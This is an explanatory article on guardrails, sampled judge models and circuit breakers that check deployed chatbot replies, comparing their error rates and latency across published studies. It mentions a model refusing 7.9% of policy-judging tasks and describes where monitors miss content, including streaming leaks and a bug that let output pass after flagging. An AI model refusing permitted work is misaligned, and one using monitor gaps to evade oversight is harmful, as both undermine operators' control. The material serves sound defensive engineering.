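# Guardrails, sampled judge models and circuit breakers in deployed LLM applications: what each catches and what it costs

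## How a chatbot is checked while it runs

A customer-service chatbot today usually runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. A company gives the model instructions, access to its help articles and sometimes tools, such as a function that cancels an order. The model writes a new reply to every message, and nobody approves these replies in advance. Most are fine, but some contain an invented rule, a wrong price, or advice on a subject the company wants to avoid. Tests before launch catch some of these faults, but customers phrase things in ways the tests don't include, and the articles, prices and model change after launch.

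Operators add controls that work on live traffic. A *guardrail* is a check outside the main model that can block, change or redirect a single message before the user sees the result. A *judge model* is a second language model that scores replies or whole conversations against written criteria, usually after delivery. A *circuit breaker* stops or reduces the whole service, or one of its functions, when a monitored signal passes a limit.

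### The path of one message

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks its chatbot on day 40 whether she can still send back a kettle.

Her message first meets an input guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. The application attaches context such as session data, and a fast language model then decides whether to allow or block the request. The kettle question passes because a shop's chatbot is meant to answer such questions. The guardrail should block a request for medical advice or an attempt to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. An application can also redirect a customer instead of refusing. In the customer triage agent that *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) presents, a separate LLM component detects signs of vulnerability and guides the customer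 to another channel, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team.

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, part of the documentation for its open guardrail library, lists five stages at which a chatbot can be checked: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Retrieval checks filter the documents the system has found before they enter the model's prompt. Execution checks control which tools may run and with what arguments. Input and output checks are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

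Say the model retrieves the returns policy, misreads it, and drafts a reply promising 60 days. The output guardrail is the last check before the customer sees this draft. The delivery company DoorDash built one for the chatbot that supports its couriers. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system compares each draft with the relevant help articles and sends suspicious drafts to a more expensive LLM check, an arrangement known as a cascade. The courier sees only a reply that has passed. If a draft fails, the system can try again or hand over to a human agent. This kind of check has a fair chance of catching the 60-day error, since the correct number is in the returns policy.

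Uber runs its input and output guardrails synchronously, so the customer waits while each message is checked. Pal and colleagues argue that a blocking decision has to come before the agent starts or before the user reads the answer. Some designs relax this for input checks. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, describes an input guardrail that can run in parallel with the main model. This saves time, but the model may do work that is wasted if the guardrail trips, and the guide recommends the blocking form where starting the agent is too costly or too risky.

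Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it, which leaves no finished text to check. The guardrail in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, offers two modes. In synchronous mode, it holds back the whole reply and checks it in one pass. In streaming mode, it checks each sentence once it is complete and forwards it immediately. The user sees text sooner in streaming mode, but if the third sentence fails, the first two are already on the screen. This mode may also miss faults that only show across several sentences.

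Checking a chatbot's text also cannot undo its actions. If the model has already called the shop's refund function, blocking the sentence that announces the refund does not bring the money back. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect, and to pause for human approval before sensitive actions such as cancellations. It also warns that when several agents pass work along, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. Uber's guardrails do not inspect intermediate actions.

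### After the reply has gone out

If the output guardrail misses the error, the customer reads that she has 60 days. No later mechanism can undo that, and she may already be acting on it.

After the reply has been sent, a judge model can read the transcript and score it against the company's criteria, often with a written reason. DoorDash's judge checks five aspects of quality, including whether the system retrieved the right article and whether the answer was accurate. Because the customer is no longer waiting, the judge can be a larger and slower model than a guardrail, and it can take in the whole conversation. It also costs money per transcript, so many operators score only some of them. Microsoft recommends evaluating the quality and safety of production traffic "at a sampled rate" after deployment. An example in the documentation of Pydantic, a maker of developer tools, runs a cheap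 check on every request and an LLM judge on 1% of them, which would give the kettle reply a 1% chance of being scored by the judge.

When it does, somebody has to act on the result for it to make a difference. At DoorDash, staff used the judge's findings to rewrite misleading help articles, which improved the answers that later couriers got. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested a deployed food-ordering agent from their own company, Lumivate, on generated conversations. The built-in judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the automatic gate, which had the power to block, failed none of the 220. The gate did not use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded assertions.

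A circuit breaker is one way to make that connection, though the idea is older than chatbots. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's software-engineering website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing it. A programmer wraps calls to another program in code that counts failures. Once the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips, and further calls return an error immediately without reaching the other program. An operator or a successful trial call resets the breaker. It was meant to stop one unresponsive component from tying up everything that depends on it.

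In a chatbot, a circuit breaker can switch off the returns function or replace the normal replies with a fallback, such as a weaker model, a fixed text or a human agent. A conventional breaker counts timeouts and connection errors, so it misses a wrong reply, such as 60 days instead of 30, that arrives promptly and raises no error. The gate that Zhang and colleagues studied had the same limitation. On an earlier set of 381 conversations it did report 121 failures, but in every one the agent had returned no response. To react to bad content, a breaker needs a signal about content, such as the share of replies that the guardrail blocks or the judge marks as bad.

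Only a check that acts before delivery can keep a bad reply from reaching a customer. The judge and the breaker limit how many more follow. If a breaker trips after the judge finds five bad replies, and the judge scores 1% of traffic without error, customers will already have received about 500 bad replies. A breaker that counts guardrail blocks can trip sooner, and the replies it counts never reach customers, but it does not detect faults that the guardrail misses.

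*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also uses the name "circuit breaker" for a training method that alters a model so that its internal processing breaks off when it begins to generate harmful output. This method works inside a single reply, whereas the service-level breaker cuts off traffic to the model without changing it.

### Measuring errors and delay

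Guardrails and judges can err by passing something bad or flagging something good. Suppose a check reviews 1,000 replies, 40 of which are bad, and flags 54 replies, 30 bad and 24 good.

| Measure | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all replies that are truly bad | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |
| Miss rate | Share of bad replies that the check lets through | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| Sensitivity | Share of bad replies that the check flags | 30 of 40, or 75% |
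| False-block rate | Share of acceptable replies that the check blocks | 24 of 960, or 2.5% |
| Specificity | Share of good replies that the check leaves unflagged | 936 of 960, or 97.5% |
| Flag rate | Share of all replies that the check flags, rightly or wrongly | 54 of 1,000, or 5.4% |

Miss rate and sensitivity add up to 100%, and so do false-block rate and specificity when the check blocks whatever it flags. Miss rate and false-block rate therefore give the same information as sensitivity and specificity. The first pair is more convenient for a guardrail, because its errors directly affect users, while the second is usual for a judge. Some papers use other terms or definitions. Pal and colleagues call the miss rate the "false-approved rate". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the correct reply as the positive case, so their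 "sensitivity" corresponds to specificity in the table, and vice versa.

Of the six measures, the flag rate is the only one an operator can read directly from a dashboard. All the others require someone to establish which replies were truly bad. The flag rate can differ from the base rate, and in the case above they are 5.4% and 4%. Even if the two match, the check may be worthless, since one that picked 40 replies at random would also show a flag rate of exactly 4%. Uber's engineers make the same point about their own monitoring. They use allow and block rates to find examples worth investigating, and get error rates only from examples with known labels or independent review.

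A judge's errors can make a system look better or worse than it is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overstates the system's accuracy if fewer than 75% of the answers are really correct, and understates it if more than 75% are. Evaluators can correct for this if they have enough human-labelled replies to estimate the judge's two error rates.

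Delay should be measured by percentile because an average hides the slow calls. P90 latency is the time within which 90% of calls finish, and P99 latency is the time within which 99% finish. When Pal and colleagues sent 50 queries a second to their guardrail model on a single accelerator chip, the median call took about 25 milliseconds, the P90 was 61 and the P99 was 104, so the slowest 1% of calls took more than four times as long as the median. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application.

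### A worked example: 100,000 replies a day

A customer-service chatbot with the properties below serves as a numerical example of how the mechanisms work. All the figures are assumptions, and a "bad" reply is one that a careful human reviewer with the company's policies at hand would reject.

- The chatbot drafts 100,000 replies a day, and 0.5% of them are bad.
- An output guardrail checks every draft. Its miss rate is 10% and its false-block rate is 0.5%.
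- A judge model scores 5% of the replies that go out, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%.

The assumed figures are within reason. Uber reports that its guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2% in production. Those figures are self-reported and cover only Uber's system, and the guardrail assumed here wrongly allows considerably more. The judge's 5% sample is larger than the 1% in Pydantic's example. The base rate is the least certain assumption, because operators rarely know it.

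The guardrail acts first. Of the 100,000 drafts, 500 are bad. The guardrail blocks 450 of these (90%) and lets 50 through to customers. It also blocks about 498 (0.5%) of the 99,500 good drafts, and the customers who would have received them get the fallback instead of a correct answer.

| Drafts in one day | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 500 bad | 450 | 50 |
| 99,500 good | about 498 | about 99,002 |

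More than half of the replies the guardrail blocks are therefore good, even though it wrongly blocks only one good reply in 200. Good replies so outnumber bad ones that this small error rate produces as many blocks as the high catch rate on bad replies. The share of bad drafts affects the two kinds of error very differently. If 1% of the drafts were bad instead of 0.5%, the number of bad replies delivered would double to 100, while the number of good replies blocked would fall only from 498 to 495. A better main model would reduce the number of bad replies delivered but barely change the number of good replies blocked, which depends on the guardrail's false-block rate.

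## What guardrails on every message catch and miss

The worked example assumed a guardrail with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 0.5% but left its method unspecified. Both rates depend on the method, and even more on whether the guardrail checks for the fault at all. Operators choose among fixed rules, comparison with stored examples, classifiers trained on categories of harm, and language models given a written policy.

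Input and output checks also receive different information. The input check receives the customer's message, perhaps with session data or earlier turns, and can assess only the request. The kettle question is harmless, so no input check can prevent the 60-day reply. The output check receives the draft and, if the operator supplies them, the customer's question and the documents behind the answer. Without the returns policy, it can still detect an insult or a card number, but it has no basis for flagging "you have 60 days".

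### Fixed rules and stored examples

The simplest guardrail searches a message for listed words or for a pattern, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. The same text always gets the same result, and an engineer can see why. Such a rule can catch card numbers that customers paste into the chat, or stop a reply that contains an internal web address. It misses anything phrased in a way the list or pattern doesn't cover, and it blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word.

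The second error may be the more common one. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, gathered public and private datasets to train a commercial guardrail and noticed that many of the labels were based on keywords. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recheck the labels of 48,218 texts in context. It changed about 21% of them, and 9,738 of the roughly 10,000 changes were from "failed" to "passed". They work for the company that sells the guardrail, and they checked only samples of the new labels by hand. But if they are right, the finding also casts doubt on test results based on such datasets, because a guardrail that correctly passes a harmless sentence is scored as wrong if the dataset labels that sentence "failed".

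A rule can also block any number in a draft that doesn't appear in the source material. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested this idea on the values an AI agent fills in when it calls a tool. Between 73% and 81% of the genuine values appeared in the conversation, word for word or nearly so. But so did 51% to 57% of the invented ones, because models often assemble a false value from unrelated fragments of the context. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, string matching scored 0.67 on data like the training data and 0.73 on unfamiliar data. The paper's own detector scored 0.97 and 0.93. In the kettle case, if the returns policy allows 60 days for faulty goods, the wrong 60 passes the rule because the policy contains that number.

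A guardrail can compare messages with stored examples, so it doesn't depend on exact wording. It does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. The guardrail computes the embedding of each new message, finds the nearest examples in a collection of acceptable and unacceptable ones, and decides by their labels and a similarity threshold. This works for recognizing the subject of a request, but it works less well for checking outputs, because a sentence that promises 30 days and one that promises 60 have similar embeddings.

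Pal and colleagues considered this method for Uber's agents. It gave the shortest delay of the four designs they compared, but they rated its accuracy low. It worked poorly on new kinds of request, and every agent needed its own examples and thresholds. They gave a higher rating to a cascade that used embeddings for the clear cases and a language model for the rest, but rejected it because it meant maintaining two systems. Their published comparison gives ratings such as "low" and "high", without measurements.

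### Classifiers trained on categories of harm

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples to do one sorting task. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), it reads a user's message or a chatbot's reply and, since its second version, has labelled the text "safe" or "unsafe" and named which categories on a fixed list it violates. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial". *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model, ran Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that counts controversial texts as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe.

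The filters that cloud and security companies sell often return a grade. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) lists the scales: Azure AI Content Safety returns a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor returns a whole number from 0 to 3, Lakera Guard returns one of five likelihood levels, and OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1. The operator must choose a cut-off grade for blocking. A stricter cut-off means fewer misses but more false blocks, so a vendor's accuracy figure means little unless the vendor also states the cut-off used.

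Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, compared 33 guard systems and general language models in *BELLS-O* (2026). For ordinary content, their input test had 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and their output test had 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies, each with the request that led to it. The table shows selected results, converted into miss rates and false-block rates.

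| System | Input: missed | Input: falsely blocked | Output: missed | Output: falsely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 5.1% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard, default setting | 10.4% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 25.9% | 2.3% | 30.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.6% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| Azure text analysis (one run only) | 47.1% | 1.7% | – | – |
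| GPT-5.2 with a one-line instruction | 10.5% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |

Miss rates vary widely, and the setting matters as much as the product. Switching Qwen3Guard to loose mode raises its miss rate from 5.1% to 17.7% on inputs and from 4.2% to 11.2% on outputs. GPT-5.2, a general model without special training for this job, does not differ significantly from the best classifier on outputs.

Llama Guard 4 and GPT-5.2 both miss far fewer harmful replies than harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, another general model, shows the largest gap, missing 35.4% of requests and 7.9% of replies. A likely reason is that a harmful reply states explicitly what the request only implies. However, the two tests differ somewhat, because the output test leaves out hate speech and uses only replies written by a language model without safety training.

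An overall miss rate can also hide large differences between categories. Azure's filter caught 90% or more of the hate speech, sexual content and self-harm requests, but only 7% of the requests about computer crime and 13% of those about invading someone's privacy. Llama Guard 4 caught 82% of harmful replies overall, but 43% of those about dishonest conduct, such as taking credit for a colleague's ideas. Each category has only about 100 harmful examples, so its figure is uncertain by around nine percentage points either way, but these differences are much larger than that.

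The false-block rates of 0.0% call for more caution, because each means only that a system blocked none of 300 harmless messages. Waibl and colleagues put the upper end of the 95% interval at 1.3%, which would stop almost 1,300 good replies a day in the worked example. The test also deliberately left out borderline messages. Real customers write plenty of these, such as questions about how to kill ants or complaints that a delivery driver threatened them.

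Guardrails can block considerably more acceptable messages when the subject is specialized. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail on messages based on the rules of FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. The guardrail blocked 15.4% of acceptable messages on average, with rates from 2% to 31% across the twelve risk categories. A bank could therefore see a much higher false-block rate than the vendor's general figure.

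Deliberate attempts to get past guardrails generally make their results worse, through more missed messages, more false blocks, or both.

None of the categories in these tests covers a wrong returns period, so a classifier with perfect scores in the table above would still let the 60-day reply through. Waibl and colleagues say that such systems classify harmful intent and type of content, and do not audit factual accuracy. They didn't check whether the harmful replies in their own test were factually correct.

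### A language model given a written policy

A fixed list of harms omits most of what a company forbids its chatbot to do, such as promising compensation or discussing a competitor's prices. To cover these cases, the operator can write its own rules and give them to a language model with each message. The model returns a verdict on whether the message breaks a rule, and sometimes identifies which one. The operator can change a rule by editing the text, whereas a classifier may need retraining.

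OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. It comes without a default policy, so *AprielGuard* had to write one to test it, and the results depend partly on that policy. Even general instructions can make a large difference. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a one-line question with a longer instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the full input test of harmful and harmless requests fell from 93.9% to 86.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. Adding the full list of harm categories brought GPT-5.2's accuracy back only to 89.8% and did not improve Sonnet's further. An operator who changes the model behind a guardrail therefore has to test the wording again.

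*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply longer policies. In each test, a model received one of 1,000 conversations and a policy written for that conversation, and had to identify the exact set of rules the conversation broke. At the easiest of three levels, a policy has about 16 rules that the model can judge separately. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, like a returns policy that allows 30 days except for gifts. The hardest level expresses the rules in invented terms that the policy defines, so the model can't rely on what it learned in training.

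| Share of cases with exactly the right set of rules | Easiest level | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The conversations break about six rules on average, and a guardrail has to find only one of them to block. A model that names five of the six fails this test but would still block the conversation, so these figures are not miss rates. The pattern of errors is more useful to an operator than the totals. At the easiest level, models reacted to a keyword without checking whether the chatbot had endorsed, quoted or denied the forbidden statement. When rules had exceptions, models often applied one because of a single phrase, even though the rest of the conversation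 ruled it out. That kind of error can change the verdict on a real message.

The last two rows of the table suggest a partial remedy, which is to check each rule in a separate call. The smaller, specialized model could judge most rules when given one at a time with the relevant context, but did much worse when given the whole policy. A policy with 29 rules then takes 29 calls per conversation, however, and GPT-5.5 gained much less from the split. GPT-5.5 also refused to answer in 7.9% of the whole-policy cases, which the researchers excluded from the scores. A live guardrail has to handle such refusals, so its operator must decide in advance whether it fails open or fails closed.

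### Uber's Persona Guardrail

Uber's guardrail also uses a language model with a written policy, but Pal and colleagues kept the task simple. The policy consists of short descriptions of what an agent may and may not handle, and the model outputs a single token, allow or block. Each agent has separate lists of these descriptions for user messages and for its own replies.

An allowlist describes what the agent is for. Uber has a language model draft it from the agent's source code, tools and product requirements, then runs the guardrail in shadow mode and adds legitimate requests the draft missed. A blocklist describes what to refuse. For inputs, it covers known attacks and, if the agent's owner wishes, subjects outside the agent's job. For outputs, it includes harmful content, confidential information and claims to abilities the agent lacks.

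To compare the lists, the team built PAGE, a test set of 2,180 labelled messages. It covers four assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel, and contains both user requests and agent replies. The main results leave out 180 messages that mix acceptable and unacceptable content. The remaining 2,000 are split into 1,004 acceptable messages, 500 overt attacks and 496 out-of-scope messages. More than half of the out-of-scope messages would be valid for one of the other assistants, such as a flight booking sent to the banking assistant.

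| What the model had to go on | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, refined once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A model given only a general description of the agent recognizes most overt attacks, because they tend to look like attacks. Out-of-scope requests are harder to recognize because whether a flight booking, for example, is acceptable depends on which assistant receives it, and a general description evidently leaves that too vague. A blocklist does even worse, because nobody can list every subject that a banking assistant should not discuss. The engineers reviewed the first allowlist's errors and made its wording more precise,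 and this single revision cut the out-of-scope misses from 16.7% to 6.5%.

Adding the blocklist to the refined allowlist catches 27 more of the 996 bad messages and blocks 46 more of the 1,004 good ones. Half of the messages in PAGE are bad, compared with 0.5% of the 100,000 daily messages in the worked example. At the same rates, adding the blocklist there would catch about 14 more bad messages a day and block about 4,600 more good ones. Pal and colleagues conclude that the allowlist alone is the strongest setup. Uber's production policies nevertheless contain both kinds of list, and all its agents share a blocklist of attacks. Uber's engineers try to remove overlaps between the two lists, because a message that matches both gives the model conflicting instructions.

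The test favors the allowlist because the labels in PAGE come from the same allowlist that the guardrail reads, while the other setups have to guess the boundary. In a real service, someone's idea of what the agent should handle will differ from the written list, so the allowlist will lose part of this advantage. Tuning the list to the test set seems to be a smaller problem, because accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0% when the team refined the allowlist on one part of the data and scored it on another.

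The main results give too little attention to the 180 mixed messages, which attach something out of scope or hostile to a valid request. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking is right when a booking request comes with an attempted data theft, but wrong when a customer asks about returning her kettle and adds a question about descaling the new one. If every mixed message counts as acceptable, the false-block rate rises from 3.6% to 17.1%.

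Uber used a separate test on one representative agent to choose the model. It ruled out the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tried because, including network time, they could not reliably answer within 100 milliseconds. The models it could run itself compared as follows.

| Model | Benign requests approved (three sets) | Out-of-scope requests approved | Generic attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
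| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The deployed model let through more of the generic attacks than any other model. Uber accepted this because the smaller models blocked too many legitimate customers and the closest alternative was too slow. The choice is defensible because nearly all real traffic is legitimate. The paper does not state how many requests each set contained.

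The 95-millisecond figure comes from this comparison. In the separate serving test described earlier, the finished system was much faster, with a median of no more than about 25 milliseconds. Its P90 hardly changed with load and never fell below 57 milliseconds. Its P99 was 77 milliseconds at 5 queries a second and exceeded Uber's 100-millisecond mark at 30 queries a second. Answering with a single token helps keep the system fast. So does reusing the instructions and policy text, which make up about 93% of each prompt and can be processed once because they don't change.

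Speed also depends on a cap on message length. The system rejects prompts above 4,096 tokens before they reach the model, and 2.1% of a sample of 23,738 production prompts exceeded that limit. If the application treats such a rejection as a block, it refuses some customers' long but legitimate messages without checking their content.

Uber first scores a new policy on clear-cut cases, attacks, and samples of live traffic, all separate from the examples that prompted the change. Someone who did not write the policy then reviews it. Next, the policy runs in shadow mode, without blocking anything, while the team examines where it disagrees with the active policy. It then starts blocking on a limited share of traffic. If anything gets worse, Uber keeps or restores the previous policy.

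Uber's self-reported production figures are under 1% falsely blocked and under 2% falsely allowed, but Pal and colleagues give no sample sizes and do not say what the 2% is a share of. In PAGE, the corresponding rate is a share of the bad messages. If the production figure is too, it is hard to reconcile with the 15% of generic attacks that the same model approved in the comparison, unless the policy has improved since or real attacks are easier to spot. If it is a share of all traffic, it is little use as a measure of what the guardrail misses, because in the worked example a guardrail that never blocked anything would falsely allow only 0.5%.

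Uber's evaluation did not cover attacks spread over several turns or the tool calls an agent makes. Guardrails built for messages can do badly on tool calls. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several guard models records of complete agent runs and scored the models by F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect score is 100. Averaged over three test sets, Qwen3Guard scored 19.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 15.7, against 84.4 for the general model GPT-5.4. Results for single tool calls were less consistent, with Qwen3Guard scoring 0 on one set and 77.3 on another. A check for harmful language would miss a refund call with a valid order number but the wrong amount, because nothing in the call's wording is offensive.

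### Invented facts and policies

The allowlist has the same gap. A returns chatbot is supposed to discuss the returns period, so the allowlist lets the 60-day promise through. To catch the error, an output check needs the returns policy and a way to compare the reply with it. DoorDash's guardrail works this way, comparing each draft with the help articles.

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) measured such checks on a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints against companies. Legal experts held 115 conversations with it, of about seven turns each. The researchers ran two existing detectors and one of their own on the replies, and human annotators judged which flagged passages lacked support in the chatbot's documents.

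| Detector | Invented passages found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 96.9% | 30.6% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 98.4% | 27.9% |
| HalluDetect, using Llama 3.1 | 80.6% | 54.6% |
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 94.3% | 54.3% |

The two existing detectors catch nearly everything they should, but around 70% of their flags are wrong. Their developers designed them for single questions and answers. In a conversation, they also flag polite offers of help, follow-up questions and common-sense remarks, because none of these appears in a document. An output guardrail that blocked every flagged reply would therefore block many good ones.

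HalluDetect retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used, adds a summary of the conversation, and has a language model list every unsupported statement. A second step rates each statement's severity from 1 to 5 and drops those below 4. In one example, it kept an unsupported phone number rated 5 and dropped "Feel free to ask", which was rated 1. Almost half of the remaining flags were still wrong. One was for an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the chat but the detector did not find in the legal documents.

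The results may overstate HalluDetect's accuracy, since the annotators worked from its output and could more easily overlook inventions it had missed. The test conversations also contained about four detected inventions each. In a service where only one reply in 200 is bad, the same detector would check far more good text for every invention, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong. Anaokar and colleagues don't report how often it flags a good reply, which an operator would need to know to work out the number of false blocks.

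This kind of check also relies on the documents being correct. If the shop shortened its returns period from 60 days to 30 last week and nobody updated the help article, the chatbot will promise 60 days, and the guardrail will approve the draft because it matches the old article.

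## What guardrails cost in latency and compute

Checking every message adds delay if the customer has to wait for the result. It also uses compute, because a second program reads what the main model has read or written. Delay and compute don't always rise together. A check that runs at the same time as the main model uses compute but may add no delay, while even a small check on a finished reply can keep the customer waiting several seconds for the first word.

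### Where the check sits

Suppose the shop's model takes 0.5 seconds to produce the first words of its answer about the kettle, 1.2 seconds to complete the first sentence and 3.5 seconds to finish. Suppose also that a check takes 0.1 seconds. The customer's wait depends on where the operator puts the check.

| Placement of the check | First words appear after | Whole reply appears after |
|---|---|---|
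| No check | 0.5 s | 3.5 s |
| On the request, before the model starts | 0.6 s | 3.6 s |
| On the request, in parallel with the model | 0.5 s | 3.5 s |
| On each sentence of the reply | 1.3 s | 3.6 s |
| On the finished reply | 3.6 s | 3.6 s |

A check that must finish before generation starts adds its full duration to the latency of every message. In exchange, the main model does no work on a request that fails the check, and it can't call a tool before the check finishes.

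A parallel check starts at the same moment as the main model, and the application holds the reply back until it has the verdict. The customer waits for whichever takes longer, the check or the model's first token (a token is a word or part of one). This gives:

**added delay = check time − time to first token, or zero if the check finishes first**

When a check runs in parallel with the model, one that takes 0.1 seconds adds no latency, and one that takes 0.8 seconds adds 0.3 seconds. The operator can therefore use a slower and more accurate check than if it ran before the model. The model may already be processing a request that fails the check, so tools with side effects should still wait until the check passes.

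When a check runs on the finished reply, the user sees no text until the check is done. The check still takes 0.1 seconds, but the first words appear 3.1 seconds later than they would without it, and longer replies mean longer waits. In return, the check covers the complete text, and the application never has to withdraw anything the user has seen. A chatbot that answers by e-mail sends the whole reply at once, so the check delays it by only 0.1 seconds.

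### Checking a reply as it streams

Checking each sentence separately is a compromise. The customer waits only for the first sentence and its check, but each reply needs several checks, any of which can be wrong. If a reply has four sentences and each check has the worked example's 0.5% false-block rate, about 2% of good replies lose at least one sentence, or about 1,975 a day instead of 498. The real number would probably be lower, because this calculation treats the four errors as independent and in practice they would tend to overlap. Compute also rises, because checking the fourth sentence may require processing the first three again, unless the earlier results are stored.

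*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an output classifier that checks the reply after every token. It scores how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, based on the text so far, and the system stops the stream once the score passes a threshold. The classifier stores its intermediate results, so each new token requires only a small extra step.

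Even this check can stop a reply too late. Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts to obtain forbidden information about chemical weapons, and their system blocked 96.7% of them. They then cut off each reply where the output classifier would have stopped it and had a language model examine what the user would already have seen. That part was harmful on its own in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, so the system stopped about 95.5% of attempts in time.

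A check can also work correctly while the software around it fails. During an earlier test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which would be enough for the shop's entire answer about the kettle. One tester seemed to have completely defeated the system until the team traced the tester's report to this error.

Some operators reduce latency by sending text to the user before a filter has checked it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Amazon Bedrock can hold back parts of a reply until a filter has checked them, but both also offer an asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and cuts the stream if the filter finds a violation. This mode adds no delay, but the user may see the offending text before the stream is cut. It also can't mask a card number, because the number has already been sent when the filter reads it.

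The application then has to withdraw what it has shown, usually by deleting the partial reply and displaying a fallback. This works on a screen the operator controls, but not if a voice system has already spoken the words or another program has acted on them. When the reply contains a wrong statement, such as "you have 60 days", a visible correction helps the customer more than deleting the sentence, but no correction can undo the disclosure of someone's address.

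### Measured delays

The time a check takes depends on the size of the guard model, the length of its input and how much it writes before deciding. Avinash and colleagues timed their own guard, Protect, and two open ones, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4, on 1,024 text requests. Each model ran on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-center chip, and could write at most two tokens. In a separate test, they timed a version of Protect that gives a verdict followed by an explanation, but they did not name the hardware.

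| Guard and output | Median | P90 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, two tokens | 22 ms | 39 ms | 51 ms |
| Protect, two tokens | 26 ms | 49 ms | 70 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, two tokens | 28 ms | 45 ms | 61 ms |
| Protect, up to the verdict | 65 ms | 72 ms | 77 ms |
| Protect, up to the end of the explanation | 653 ms | 857 ms | 1,100 ms |

The delays in the first three rows are close to the serving times Uber reported for its guardrail, and are too short for a person to notice. Protect had the highest P99 of the three. Avinash and colleagues emphasize that it had the lowest maximum delay, but a maximum depends on a single request. They don't state how many requests arrived at once. Uber's P99 rose with the load, so delays on a busy service should be longer than these.

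The last two rows show why a guard should give its verdict before its reasons. The application can act after 65 milliseconds, without waiting for the explanation, and store the explanation for auditors when it arrives. Sharma and colleagues also tried general models that reasoned before classifying, and these wrote about 233 tokens for an average input and 250 for an average output. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, each verdict would take more than two seconds.

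Such a delay before every chat reply would annoy customers, but they can more easily accept it once, before an agent cancels an order. If the agent takes ten steps and the guard reasons about each, the checks together take more than 20 seconds. The extra time doesn't always improve accuracy. In Avinash and colleagues' tests on text, the version of Protect that reasoned first was worse at finding violations in all four categories than the version that gave only a verdict. For toxic messages, its F1 score was 78.2, compared with 82.7 for the verdict-only version. Protect is based on a small model, however, and larger models may gain more from reasoning.

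Operators often run several guards on the same message. Running them in parallel is faster than running them in sequence, where their delays add up, because the customer waits only for the slowest guard. But a message is still more likely to be delayed by a slow call than it would be with a single guard. If four guards each exceed their P99 latency independently in 1% of calls, almost 4% of messages wait for at least one slow guard.

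### The compute cost of a second reader

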